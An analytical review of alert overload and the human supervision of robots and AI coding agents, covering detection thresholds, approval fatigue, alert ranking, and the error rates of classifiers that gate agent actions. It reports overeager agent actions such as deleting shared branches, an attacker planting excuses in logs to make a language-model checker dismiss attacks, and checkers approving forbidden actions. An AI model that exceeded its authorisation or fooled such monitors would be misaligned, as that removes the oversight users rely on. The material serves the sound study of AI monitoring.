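Sorkin and Woods modelled a detector and a busy operator as imperfect judges, each working from noisy evidence. They concluded that the best threshold for the detector alone is not the best for the detector and operator together.

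A lower threshold sends the operator more genuine problems, but it also leaves her less time for each alert. A designer who tunes the detector in isolation considers only the first effect.

The 10,000-check example can show how large the second effect is. Suppose the supervisor now divides her eight hours equally among the day's alerts, up to two minutes each, instead of leaving the surplus unopened. With two minutes, her own judgement has a d' of 3. With less time, d' falls in proportion to the square root of the time, as it would if she were averaging independent pieces of evidence. She confirms an alert if her evidence is past the halfway point between her two curves.

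| Detector's threshold | Time per alert | Her d' | Real problems she confirms | False alarms she acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2 minutes | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 2 minutes | 3.0 | 7.9 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 43 seconds | 1.8 | 7.6 | 124 |
| 1.36 | 33 seconds | 1.6 | 7.4 | 190 |

A threshold of 1.5 was best for the detector alone when a miss was as bad as 1,000 false alarms. For the detector and supervisor together, it is worse than 2.0, because the supervisor confirms slightly fewer real problems and interferes with eight times as many harmless merges. She could limit those wrong interventions to 15 by demanding stronger evidence, but then she would confirm only 3.9 of the real problems.

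This example assumes that the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the detector's, which makes it more optimistic than Sorkin and Woods's model, where the two can rely on overlapping evidence. If the supervisor looks at the same two edits that the detector used, the harmless cases that triggered it will tend to look suspicious to her too, so she will dismiss fewer of them. Wickens and Colcombe summarise the analysis as showing that a person with a detector may do better than the person alone only if the detector's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

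The best alert threshold depends on the operator's workload, so it should change when the workload does. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes such a scheme, not yet tested, for a submarine sailor who watches for cyberattacks on top of other duties. Software would estimate how busy the crew is from the boat's depth, nearby traffic and manoeuvres, and hold back minor alerts at busy times. But the sailor is busiest in shallow, crowded water, where a real break-in would do the most damage. The scheme would therefore raise the threshold only for low-value alerts, and lower it whenever the boat's communications are open to attack.

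### One operator, several robots

Most of those experiments had one machine and one gauge. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested people who supervised several robots. Each participant watched a map on which three or six simulated robots followed set paths, with or without warning icons in a list beside the map. Everyone did all four combinations, for two and a half minutes each. Every five seconds a robot began to drift off its path. Unless the participant redirected it, it either corrected itself or stopped six seconds later. The analysis covered 21 people, after excluding one who preferred to watch and never intervened.

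Warnings helped more with six robots than with three. Without them, people took about two seconds longer to redirect a drifting robot in a team of six, and one second longer in a team of three. When people had warnings, they reacted about as fast with six robots as with three. In sessions with six robots, a median of two robots stopped completely when there were no warnings, compared with none when the warnings were on.

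More than half of the participants said that once they had warnings, they watched the list and used the map only to steer robots back. Bahodi and colleagues describe this as a loss of overview. The loss did no harm in the experiment, because the software flagged every robot that left its path. It would matter a good deal if the detector missed things, particularly for coordination problems. A supervisor who looks only at alerts gives up the overview that the human observers of Kaminka and Tambe's helicopters had.

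The experiment provides little evidence about overload. Every warning marked a robot that really had left its path, although some of these robots would have recovered without help. Robots also left their paths equally often in both team sizes, whereas in a real team the number of alerts would normally grow with the number of robots.

Bahodi and colleagues also describe Olsen and Wood's fan-out model, an older way to estimate how many robots one person can handle. It uses the time a robot can work unattended and the time a person needs to put it right. If a robot runs for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one person can keep five going in rotation, assuming that robots never need help at the same moment. Cummings and colleagues added the time that robots spend waiting, including the time the operator takes to work out what is happening after switching robots. The number a person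 could manage fell by 36% to 67%, which would reduce five robots to two or three. Every false alarm adds to this waiting time, since the operator has to switch to a robot that needs nothing and then switch back.

### Hospitals and security centres

The most quoted figures on alert overload come from hospitals and from companies that sell security software. They vary in quality, and many papers cite them secondhand.

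Conklin and colleagues report that 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid, citing Burdick and colleagues (2023). That means the share of valid alarms is somewhere between about one in seven and one in 167. They also report that intensive-care nurses face up to 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes, citing Cvach (2012). They say these alarms slow the response to real events, citing Bonafide and colleagues (2015) among others, but don't give the size of the delay.

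According to Vectra AI (2023), the average team in a security centre receives 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them, and considers 83% false. Vectra AI sells threat-detection software, so it has an interest in finding that existing tools overwhelm people.

The survey's figure of 83% false alerts is also hard to reconcile with the large centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite, where 0.01% of alerts were linked to true attacks. The survey's figure leaves 17% of alerts as genuine, which is 1,700 times as high. The most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things, since an alert about a forgotten server or a forbidden download can be correct without any attack behind it. Anyone who borrows a precision figure for agent teams should first check what counted as genuine.

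Researchers agree more about how analysts cope with too many alerts. Ndichu and colleagues, drawing on research by Alahmadi and colleagues, say that analysts use rules to suppress whole types of alert, skim by severity, and rely on the severity score that the tool assigns. Citing the same research, Conklin and colleagues say that analysts learn to ignore types of alert that harmless local activity explains, and they call this rational.

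Switching off a type of alert that is usually false is rational on average but still risky. Suppose the price service has many functions that write straight to the database at start-up, and each one sets off a false alarm about the cache. A supervisor who switches off that type of alert saves hours, but she won't be alerted when an agent adds a bulk update that runs in the middle of the day.

### People who supervise AI agents

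Agents often ask for approval before they act, as coding tools do with their permission prompts. Agents carry on when a supervisor ignores an alert, but an agent that has asked for approval waits until she answers. When she is tired, the quickest way to get work moving again is to say yes. Reflexive approval is a different habit from distrusting alerts, but either one can let a real failure through.

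In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the term "approval fatigue" for the state in which people have stopped paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper reviews other people's evidence and reports no new experiment. They argue that supervision wears down the abilities it requires. Agents produce more steps than a person can follow, so she stops following them closely. She also does less of the underlying work herself, so she loses practice and becomes a worse judge of the agents' output. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same irony of automation in 1983, writing that operators become less ready for the cases a machine can't handle as the machine handles more of the work.

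The paper's most useful evidence for coordination problems comes from Dhanorkar and colleagues, who studied experienced developers overseeing coding agents. The developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (tests of small pieces of a program in isolation). These shortcuts are reasonable for judging a single agent, but they would fail on the price service, where both edits follow their plans and pass their own tests.

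The evidence that supervision erodes ability over time is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' accounts of their own boredom and distance from the code, studies of lost skills in other kinds of automated work, and brain recordings from people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay writers weren't supervising agents, and people don't always judge their own decline accurately. The argument is plausible and has a long history in aviation, but measuring supervisors' accuracy over months of work with agents would provide stronger evidence than all of these sources.

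Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Getty's experiment suggests another reply, which is that people adapt to a stream of mostly false warnings by responding late.

Approvals may also influence how later agents behave. If developers count each approval as a success when they train the next model, inattentive supervisors will reward whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a possibility but do not show that it has happened.

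An outside observer can't easily tell whether a supervisor has stopped reading. An approval rate of 99% could mean that she checks carefully and the agents are good, or that she checks nothing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the task is more complicated. They also suggest planting known errors in the agents' output and counting how many the supervisor catches, which gives clearer evidence because shorter reviews could also come from growing skill. They acknowledge that both methods are workplace surveillance, and an employer could use them for other purposes.

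### From seconds to minutes

A nurse can often judge an alarm by looking at the patient, but a supervisor may have to read two agents' work to judge an alert about them. If each alarm takes ten seconds, 350 alarms take about an hour, while 350 alerts at two minutes each take nearly 12 hours. Because of this difference in checking time, far fewer alerts are needed to overload a supervisor of agents, regardless of any psychological effects.

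An alert is worth checking only if precision × B exceeds c, so a check that takes twelve times as long needs twelve times the precision if the benefit of a catch is the same. An alert about agents that is right one time in 50 may therefore not justify interrupting the supervisor's work, even though a ward alarm with the same precision may be worth a glance across the ward.

One advantage of agent alerts over bedside alarms is that many can wait. If the software holds a merge until someone has looked at it, responding an hour later only delays the merge by an hour. A slow response is more dangerous when the agents keep building on the faulty code in the meantime.

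Supervisors of agents also get poorer feedback. Dixon's students learned within 30 seconds whether they had been right, but a supervisor who wrongly dismisses an alert about stale prices may hear about it from a customer weeks later, or never. She will therefore remember the false alarms, which took up her time, much better than the real problems she dismissed. This makes her more likely to trust her alerts less than their accuracy warrants.

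A supervisor of coding agents is more like Dixon's students than like the air traffic controllers who showed no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Like the students, she has other work to do and must monitor something that is hard to read, but they had only one gauge, and more than half of their alerts were genuine.

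## Choosing which alerts deserve an interruption

Software can save a supervisor's attention by deciding which of the detector's reports to show her, when, and in what form. Wilkins, Lee and Berry, at the research institute SRI International, designed their army monitoring assistant to do this and then adapted it for small teams of robots. The central distinction in their paper, first published in 2003, is between useful information and a useful interruption, and it applies equally to alerts about coding agents.

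### When information is worth an interruption

Wilkins and colleagues use "value of information" to mean how much a piece of information helps somebody make a decision. This is a more practical sense than in Claude Shannon's information theory, where the value of a message is the uncertainty it removes, whatever the message means to the person who receives it. Information is worth nothing to a person who already has it. News that all is going to plan can be worth a lot, because it supports the decision to carry on.

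The value of an alert is the benefit of drawing a person's attention to a piece of information, minus the disruption it causes. It usually rises and falls with the value of the information, but not always. Suppose the supervisor of the price service is restoring a crashed database when the detector finds that two agents are writing the same function. The information is valuable because she can save one of them the work, but an alert would have little value until she has restored the database.

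The opposite can happen too. Suppose she read this morning that the bulk update bypasses the cache, and this afternoon she is about to switch the cache on for every customer. A reminder would contain nothing new, but it could prevent a serious mistake. Someone with perfect memory and unlimited attention would never need such a reminder, and the two values would be the same for that person.

A system should rank alerts by how much time they are likely to save, not only by how likely they are to be genuine. An alert with a 50% chance of saving ten minutes saves five minutes on average, while one with a 5% chance of saving eight hours saves 24 minutes. The 5% alert should rank higher, even though it is ten times less likely to be genuine.

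### Ten inputs and four priorities

Wilkins and colleagues' programs sort alerts into a few levels, using rules developed with military experts, rather than expressing each alert's value in minutes. They thought nobody could list all of a commander's options and assign a value to every outcome, including how the foreign press would report the battle. Precise figures from a poor model would also create false confidence. They compare this to driving, where the exact reading of the fuel gauge matters only if it changes whether the driver stops for fuel.

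They list ten inputs that most such systems could use.

| Input | How it affects the value of an alert |
|---|---|
| The plan | Shows which places, times and units matter most |
| Standing policies | Put threats to life above everything else |
| What the user knows | Makes news the user already has worthless |
| What the system knows | Shows whether a report is new or only confirms the current picture |
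| The user's workload | Lowers the value of minor alerts at busy times |
| Time and computing power | Limit how much analysis a report can get |
| Information about adversaries | Helps to show whether a movement fits their plans or habits |
| Uncertainty | Raises the value of anything that reduces it |
| Age | Makes old reports worthless once newer ones arrive, but makes a reminder more valuable as an earlier alert fades from memory |
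| Source | Lets a human observer count for more or less than a sensor |

The working programs used much less than this. To gauge how busy or attentive the user was, they had only general signs such as the pace of the operation. They also kept a history of past alerts, and Wilkins and colleagues assumed that users knew about anything in a recent alert.

The army program used the military's four existing priority levels. The highest, "flash", was mostly for threats to life, such as first contact with the enemy or a risk that friendly units would fire on each other. The next was "immediate", and lower-priority alerts generally concerned threats to the plan. Each level had its own presentation, which might differ in colour, text size or sound. In a fast-moving battle, the program could hide all but the flash alerts.

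### One squad, late and out of position

Suppose the plan sends a squad of ten soldiers to Objective Golf by 07:00. The program first has to decide where the squad is. For a movement, it averages the soldiers' positions, although on a curved road that average may be a spot where nobody is standing. The right test for whether the squad has arrived depends on its job. One soldier at Golf may be enough to watch a valley, while an attack may need all ten.

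At 07:00 the squad is still 400 metres short. With the program's default settings, the alerts would then go roughly as follows.

1. For the first 30 seconds nothing happens, because the program treats a shorter delay as unimportant. A tightly timed plan could cut this to ten seconds.
2. At 07:00:30 the program can issue a schedule alert. It can also issue an out-of-position alert, because the squad is more than 150 metres from where it should be.
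3. Position reports keep arriving, several a second. For the next 120 seconds the program suppresses any further alert of the same type about the same squad.
4. After that, a repeat depends on whether the situation has become worse by a set amount. If the user has chosen a doubling of the distance, the program stays silent when the squad strays to 500 metres from Golf and alerts again at 800. Repeats generally get a lower priority.
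5. Twelve minutes after the first alert, it expires. The user may have forgotten it by now, so it no longer counts as a reason to suppress a new one.

If several squads in one platoon are in trouble, the program can merge their alerts into one about the platoon.

The program suppresses an alert as a repeat only if it matches an earlier one in both type and unit. In one example from its test log, it alerted a company commander at 07:58 that his 2nd Platoon was a kilometre from its planned line. Seven minutes later it issued a flash alert because the same platoon had come close to a platoon from another company, and either might fire on the other. Suppressing every alert about 2nd Platoon for twelve minutes would have hidden this more dangerous problem.

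Friendly units are nearly always near one another, so a simple distance check produced far too many friendly-fire alerts. The program therefore uses the area that the army plan assigns to each unit. It doesn't issue an alert while two units stay inside their own areas, even if they are within range of each other's weapons.

For coding agents, elapsed time is a poor guide to when a dismissed alert should return. If the supervisor dismissed an alert about the bulk update because the update runs only at start-up, the alert will still be false twelve minutes later. It becomes worth repeating when somebody edits the cache, the update or any code that determines when the update runs. A program that recorded her reason for dismissing it could watch for those edits.

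Merging alerts would help coding teams even more than army units. A program could turn the 496 alerts about 32 agents rewriting one file into a single alert that names the file. But if two of those agents also disagree about whether prices are in dollars or cents, merging all alerts about the file would hide that disagreement. Grouping alerts by cause avoids this, although the software then has to work out the cause.

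### What the evaluations counted

Wilkins and colleagues tested the army program against a detailed military simulator in two scenarios. One lasted 20 minutes. The other covered 13.5 hours, but only the last 90 minutes were simulated in detail, during which more than 45,000 events reached the program's first filter and 13,000 passed through it. Commanders at three levels in the longer scenario received the following alerts.

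| Type of alert | Battalion (400–600 people and vehicles) | Company (about 100) | Platoon (about 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy near a friendly unit | 33 | 19 | 6 |
| Activity on a watched route | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Activity at a watched place | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Event that triggers a backup plan | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of friendly fire | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Off schedule | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Out of position | 2 | 1 | 0 |
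| Stated total | 78 | 36 | 7 |
| Flash alerts within the total | 26 | 14 | 2 |

The battalion's alert counts by type add up to 74, but the stated total is 78. All but five of the alerts came in the last 90 minutes, at an average of one every 74 seconds.

SRI's own staff and the military experts working with them judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts had too little value to justify issuing them, and none of those were flash alerts. They also concluded that the program had issued an alert about every important situation. Wilkins and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective and that they had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would harm a user's performance. They chose to risk issuing too many alerts rather than too few.

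The robot program ran in simulation and on two real robots that searched for and chased two others. Wilkins and colleagues again report alerts for every important situation, but they give no count of unwanted ones, so the figure of under 10% comes from the army scenario alone. The robot tests did show the value of waiting before alerting someone. A robot may look stuck when it is pausing for a satellite signal, or seem to be going the wrong way when it is only turning. When a robot lost sight of its target, its control software needed the alert at once, but the alert to the person could wait, because the robot might find the target again.

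These evaluations are weakest on real problems that the programs suppressed. Wilkins and colleagues don't explain how the judges decided which situations were important, or whether the judges examined the reports that the program had suppressed. The boundary rule could hide a real danger, since two units inside their own areas might still face the wrong way and fire on each other. Wilkins and colleagues left that case for future work. A better test would have had judges review a sample of both shown and suppressed reports without knowing which were which.

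They also report no comparison of commanders with and without the program, so we can't tell from the evaluation whether the alerts improved anyone's decisions. Most of the alerts were about the enemy. Of the battalion's 74 listed alerts, only the nine about friendly fire clearly concern a coordination problem.

### Alerts from simulated missions

Wilkins and colleagues also wanted alerts about failures that hadn't happened yet, such as a robot falling so far behind that it was bound to be late, but they left most of that for future work. Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta start with prediction in *An Alert-Generation Framework for Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*. Their robots search a disaster area so large that they are often out of contact. A supervisor gives each robot a long list of instructions, and the robot later returns with news of itself and any teammates it met.

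Their software converts each robot's instructions into a state machine, a diagram of the robot's possible tasks and the events that switch it between them. It then simulates all the state machines together many times, starting from the latest information and using estimates of how often robots break down. The supervisor lists unwanted outcomes, each with a probability threshold, and gets an alert if an outcome's estimated probability reaches its threshold.

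Suppose two robots are due to meet, and the coordination problem would be that one never arrives. A robot on its way will stop to rescue a disabled teammate if it comes across one, and may then be late. If the chance of a breakdown near its route is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 ordinary simulations will include one, so they might reveal nothing about its effects. Al-Hussaini and colleagues instead force the breakdown to happen in some runs. If the robot misses the meeting in 41% of those runs, this sequence of events adds 1% × 41%, or about 0.4%, to the total probability of a missed meeting.

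A supervisor with a threshold of 20% wouldn't get an alert about that. If news then arrived that a teammate had broken down there, the estimated chance of a missed meeting would rise to 41% and she would get one. In the test scenario, that estimate ranged from zero to 41% after such news, depending on where and when the breakdown happened. An alert at this stage leaves time to send another robot with new instructions. Few of the detectors for language-model agents warn this early.

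Some predictions don't need probabilities. If a robot couldn't reach the meeting place in time even by going in a straight line at top speed, it will certainly miss the meeting. An alert based on this calculation can't be false as long as the top speed and position are right.

When supervisors write their own conditions, a small slip can produce a flood of alerts. The paper's condition for the missed meeting should require the robots to be apart at *every* moment in the planned period, but the printed formula uses the symbol for *some* moment. Taken literally, it also covers successful meetings in which one robot arrives a little after the period begins. The results are also preliminary, since they come from a simulator that Al-Hussaini and colleagues wrote themselves and include no count of false alerts.

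The same approach would be harder with coding agents, because their next step doesn't follow from a fixed diagram. But software could use a copy of the code in place of a simulated mission. It could merge two unfinished edits in the copy, run the program and check whether a price comes out wrong.

### Showing how likely each alert is

Software can show users how strong the evidence is and let them decide. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* with 44 students playing chemical plant operators. The students did sums to order chemicals while an automatic system checked containers, 30% of which were faulty. When the system gave an alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to order a repair, and couldn't inspect the container. They lost two points for each missed fault or needless repair.

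All three versions of the system had the same d' (1.7) and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. They differed only in how they labelled the alerts. The last column below follows from the published figures.

| Version | Alerts, with the share that were genuine | Repairs ordered | Needless repairs implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | 68 red (43%) | 38 | About 22 |
| Two grades | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow | About 10 |
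| Three grades | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | About 9 |

With only one kind of alert, the students could not tell genuine alerts from false ones. Since only 43% were genuine and a needless repair carried the same penalty as a missed fault, their best policy would have been to ignore every alert. Graded alerts let them act on the strong evidence and ignore much of the weak. They made significantly fewer needless repairs, but they did not miss significantly fewer faults, and their sums did not improve.

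Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that the students ignored 33 of the 34 yellow alerts in the three-grade version. The students may have been treating yellow as green, which would have turned the display into an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested that possibility by adding a conservative alarm with no grades. People separated genuine alerts from false ones better with either the conservative alarm or the three-grade display than with a liberal alarm. But they missed the fewest problems with the conservative alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more than the others did.

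This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a liberal threshold and fix its effects with colour. In the 10,000-check example, suppose alerts above the conservative threshold are red and the extra ones from the liberal threshold are yellow. The red alerts would include 5 real problems and 13 false alarms. The yellow ones would include 4.5 real problems and about 863 false alarms, so only one in 193 would be real. A supervisor who treated yellow alerts as those students did would miss almost all the extra problems that the liberal threshold caught.

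Graded advice can even do harm when the software is good. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students look for weapons in X-ray images of bags, with a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. At 90%, people did worse with graded advice than with a plain "danger" or "safe". With graded advice their d' was 1.87, below the system's own 2.56. At 70% and 80%, the difference between the displays was not significant. The study had only six people at each level, so the result needs repeating, but it does not support the idea that more detail is always better.

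### Alarm limits in control rooms

Chemical plants and refineries have been dealing with too many alarms for longer. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites this case in *Why is alarm management an issue?* and says that every alarm should have a defined response and allow enough time to carry it out.

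The main references are EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their targets:

- In steady operation, each operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes on average. More than two is poor.
- More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in a flood.
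- About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

The ten-minute figure gives an operator time to understand the problem, correct it and see the plant recover before the next alarm. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies that sat on the committees, more than on experiments. The IChemE Safety Centre advises industries without large central control rooms to adjust the targets.

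By these standards, the army program demanded a lot of the battalion commander. He received about eight alerts every ten minutes, and a third of them had the highest priority. A battle is more like a plant emergency than steady operation, but even so, the average rate was close to the flood limit. The experts found at most one alert in ten unwanted, but they judged alerts one at a time, and a commander can be overloaded even when every alert is worth having.

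At one alert every ten minutes, the supervisor in the 10,000-check example would receive 48 in an eight-hour day. If software chose the 48 with the highest scores, she would see about 6.4 real problems a day, compared with 8.4 if she examined 240 alerts. She would miss two more real problems a day but save more than six hours.

Plants reach their targets mostly by removing alarms in advance. In a process called rationalisation, a team reviews the possible alarms, decides whether each is needed, and records the reason and the priority. It takes less work to start by fixing the few alarms that repeat most often, known as "bad actors". EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the current edition of the British guide, also covers grouping, automatic suppression and shelving. Operators shelve a nuisance alarm by hiding it temporarily, and a time limit can bring it back. Shelving with a time limit is safer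 than the permanent rules that security analysts use to silence a whole type of alert, because nobody has to remember to undo it.

A team could review a coding-agent detector's alert types in the same way. The alert "These two plans may differ" would probably fail the regulator's test because it suggests no response, while "This update bypasses the cache; hold the merge until someone checks when it runs" would pass. But rationalisation works best when equipment changes slowly enough for people to review every alarm, and agents can add a new kind of dependency in an afternoon.

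Cutting alarms can also leave people less aware of what is going on. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting the EEMUA targets may mean removing nine out of ten alarms, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant.

### Problems that nobody ranked in advance

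Any ranking needs an estimate of importance, and the most serious problem may be one that nobody thought to include. The army program recognized 37 types of mission and checked only time and place for those, so it couldn't warn a commander that casualties were about to make his mission fail. Al-Hussaini and colleagues' simulations would give a probability of zero to any kind of failure missing from their model. In the price service example, nobody could have ranked the cache problem before an agent added the cache.

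Wilkins and colleagues accept that users know things their software doesn't, and address this with the "reporting requirement", a standing order to pass on certain information even if it has no visible effect on the plan. A robot on patrol might have orders to report any fire or murder it sees. The supervisor of the price service could similarly ask to hear about any change to how the program stores or rounds money. Such orders take little effort and cover many problems that a plan leaves out, but someone still has to think of each kind of event in advance.

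People can still read low-priority alerts on a graded display, but the students left 33 of 34 yellow alerts alone, which suggests that few people will. The software could instead give a high priority to anything it doesn't recognise. This would suit a plant or an army unit with fixed procedures, where unfamiliar events are rare. But coding agents produce unfamiliar code all day, nearly all of it harmless, so the supervisor would again get too many false alarms.

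Reading a few low-ranked alerts at random does not rely on the ranking. In the 10,000-check example, the liberal detector produces about 886 alerts a day. If the supervisor reads the top 240, the other 646 contain about one real problem, and ten random picks from them would find a real problem only about once every two months. But if a new kind of failure produced 20 low-ranked alerts a day, the same ten picks would include one about every three days, and she could raise the priority of the whole type. Random reading is therefore a reasonable way to catch a new problem that keeps happening, but the supervisor will probably miss one that happens once and that the software ranks low.

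## Checking reports automatically before a person sees them

Ranking orders a detector's reports but does not check whether they are true. A second program, a checker, can investigate each report and discard those that look false, so that only the rest become alerts. The detector must use little compute because it runs on every case. It can be liberal because the checker screens its reports before a person sees them. The checker handles far fewer cases, so it can spend longer on each.

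### What a checker gains and loses

At the liberal threshold in the 10,000-check example, the detector reports 9.5 genuine problems and 876 false alarms a day. Suppose a checker keeps 90% of the genuine reports and 5% of the false ones. The supervisor then gets about 52 alerts a day, of which 8.6 are genuine. She can review these in an hour and three-quarters, compared with 30 hours for all the reports. Precision rises from 1.1% to 16%.

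The checker also discards about one real problem a day. Hit rates multiply, so a detector that catches 95% of real problems and a checker that keeps 90% of those together catch 85.5%. The pair can never catch more than 90%, however liberal the detector is. Adding another checker that kept 90% would lower the total to 77%.

Raising the detector's threshold would also have removed false alarms, so a fair comparison uses the same hit rate with and without the checker. At a hit rate of 85.5%, the detector alone would produce about 260 false alarms, compared with 44 with the checker. Without the checker, the supervisor could find about 8.4 real problems by reading the 240 highest-scoring reports. That is nearly as many as she would find with the checker, but the reading would take her whole day.

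All of this assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. A checker that only looked at the detector's score again would have to keep about 30% of the false reports to keep 90% of the genuine ones, which leaves the same 260 false alarms. The improvement from 30% to 5% has to come from information that the detector lacked or didn't use.

Even a small overlap in the two programs' errors adds many false alarms. Suppose a tenth of the false reports arise because neither program has the schedule for the price service's bulk update. The checker passes on all of those and 5% of the rest, so the supervisor gets 127 false alarms instead of 44, and her review takes four and a half hours.

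Running the two programs in sequence also gives up some accuracy to save money. On its own, this checker would have a d' of about 2.9, close to the detector's 3. Adding the two scores for every case would leave only about nine false alarms at the same hit rate, but the slow checker would have to run 10,000 times a day instead of 886.

### Asking, testing and reading

A checker can ask the agents concerned, as Kaminka and Tambe's monitor could do by radio when its two rules disagreed. In the price service, the agent that wrote the bulk update may immediately say that the update runs only at start-up. But the agent may be wrong, and a wrong answer can be persuasive. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, had a language model check security alerts while an automated attacker wrote excuses into the records, such as a claim that a support team had authorised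 a debugging tool for an urgent fix. Within eight attempts, the attacker got a small Gemini model to dismiss 56% of the attacks that the model had not already dismissed without an excuse. An agent that has misunderstood the code could be just as convincing without meaning to deceive.

Running the merged edits in a copy of the code tests for the problem without relying on anyone's account. If a wrong price comes out, the problem is real, but some doubt remains if none does, because the test may not have recreated the conditions that cause the failure. Somebody also has to write the test, and a language model may write one that fails correct code. Generating more tests to see whether they fail too doesn't reliably reveal this mistake, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026).

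A language model can also read the wider record, including both agents' instructions, their plans and the surrounding code. This is the most flexible kind of check, and most published measurements concern it.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask for the user's approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. The figure had reached 97% by the time of *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were more selective about the plans Claude proposed, rejecting 39% of them.

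Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a two-stage classifier. Actions that can't change anything and edits inside the project folder skip it. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word verdict on everything else. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates for the version it tested.

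| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action, such as deleting shared branches after a vague request to tidy up, goes beyond what the user authorised. On the real cases, the reasoning stage kept about 89% of the genuine reports and 5% of the false ones, almost the same rates as the invented checker. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

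Both stages read the same material, the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the second stage improved the results by using that evidence better. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the fast filter alone, tightened to the same hit rate, would still have blocked about 2.7% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the two stages together. A second reading can evidently help a lot when the first was hasty.

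Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what the classifier reads so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. Restoring those messages and the output of the agent's tools worsened the classifier's results on overeager actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the change's history.

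False alarms do little harm here because they rarely reach a person. The agent gets the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the job. The software stops and involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells auto mode, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and people with more to lose might do better, but they would have to refuse far more of the commands to match auto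 mode.

Auto mode would not catch the bug in the price service. Both edits are inside the project folder, and the classifier does not check edits made there. The classifier also checks only whether one agent has permission to act, not whether two agents' actions are compatible. The error rates are still useful evidence about two-stage checking, since few other companies have published error rates from real use.

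### When the deciding rule is missing

An independent test gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent may delete only that user's files, but this limit isn't in the request. The three products' checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions. They also blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones, and the researchers found no significant evidence that any checker could distinguish the two.

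The checkers had little chance of telling forbidden actions from permitted ones, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool output. Without the rule about ownership, for example, a forbidden deletion looks the same as a permitted one. Giving the checkers a short statement of the rules cut misses to between 8% and 26% and wrongful blocks to 2% or 3%.

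Stronger models and extra context didn't make up for the missing rule. For Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger checking model missed at least as many forbidden actions. For Claude Code it missed fewer, but only because it refused to answer whenever the reasoning stage consulted it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Yang and colleagues also tested nine models on the same actions, using one procedure. Letting the models read the tools' output left the miss rate at around 60% when the rules weren't stated, but cut it from 9% to 2% when they were.

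These tasks leave their limits unstated by design, whereas Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged one afterwards. That probably explains much of the difference between 54% and 17%. Chance may also explain some of it, since the Claude Code figure comes from 24 actions, and repeated passes over them gave 13, 10 and 16 misses.

For the price service, the missing rule is that every price update must clear the cache. A checker given this rule could test each new edit against it, and the agent that added the cache is best placed to write the rule down. The agents could also use the rule themselves. When Yang and colleagues gave agents the rules at the start, no agent attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

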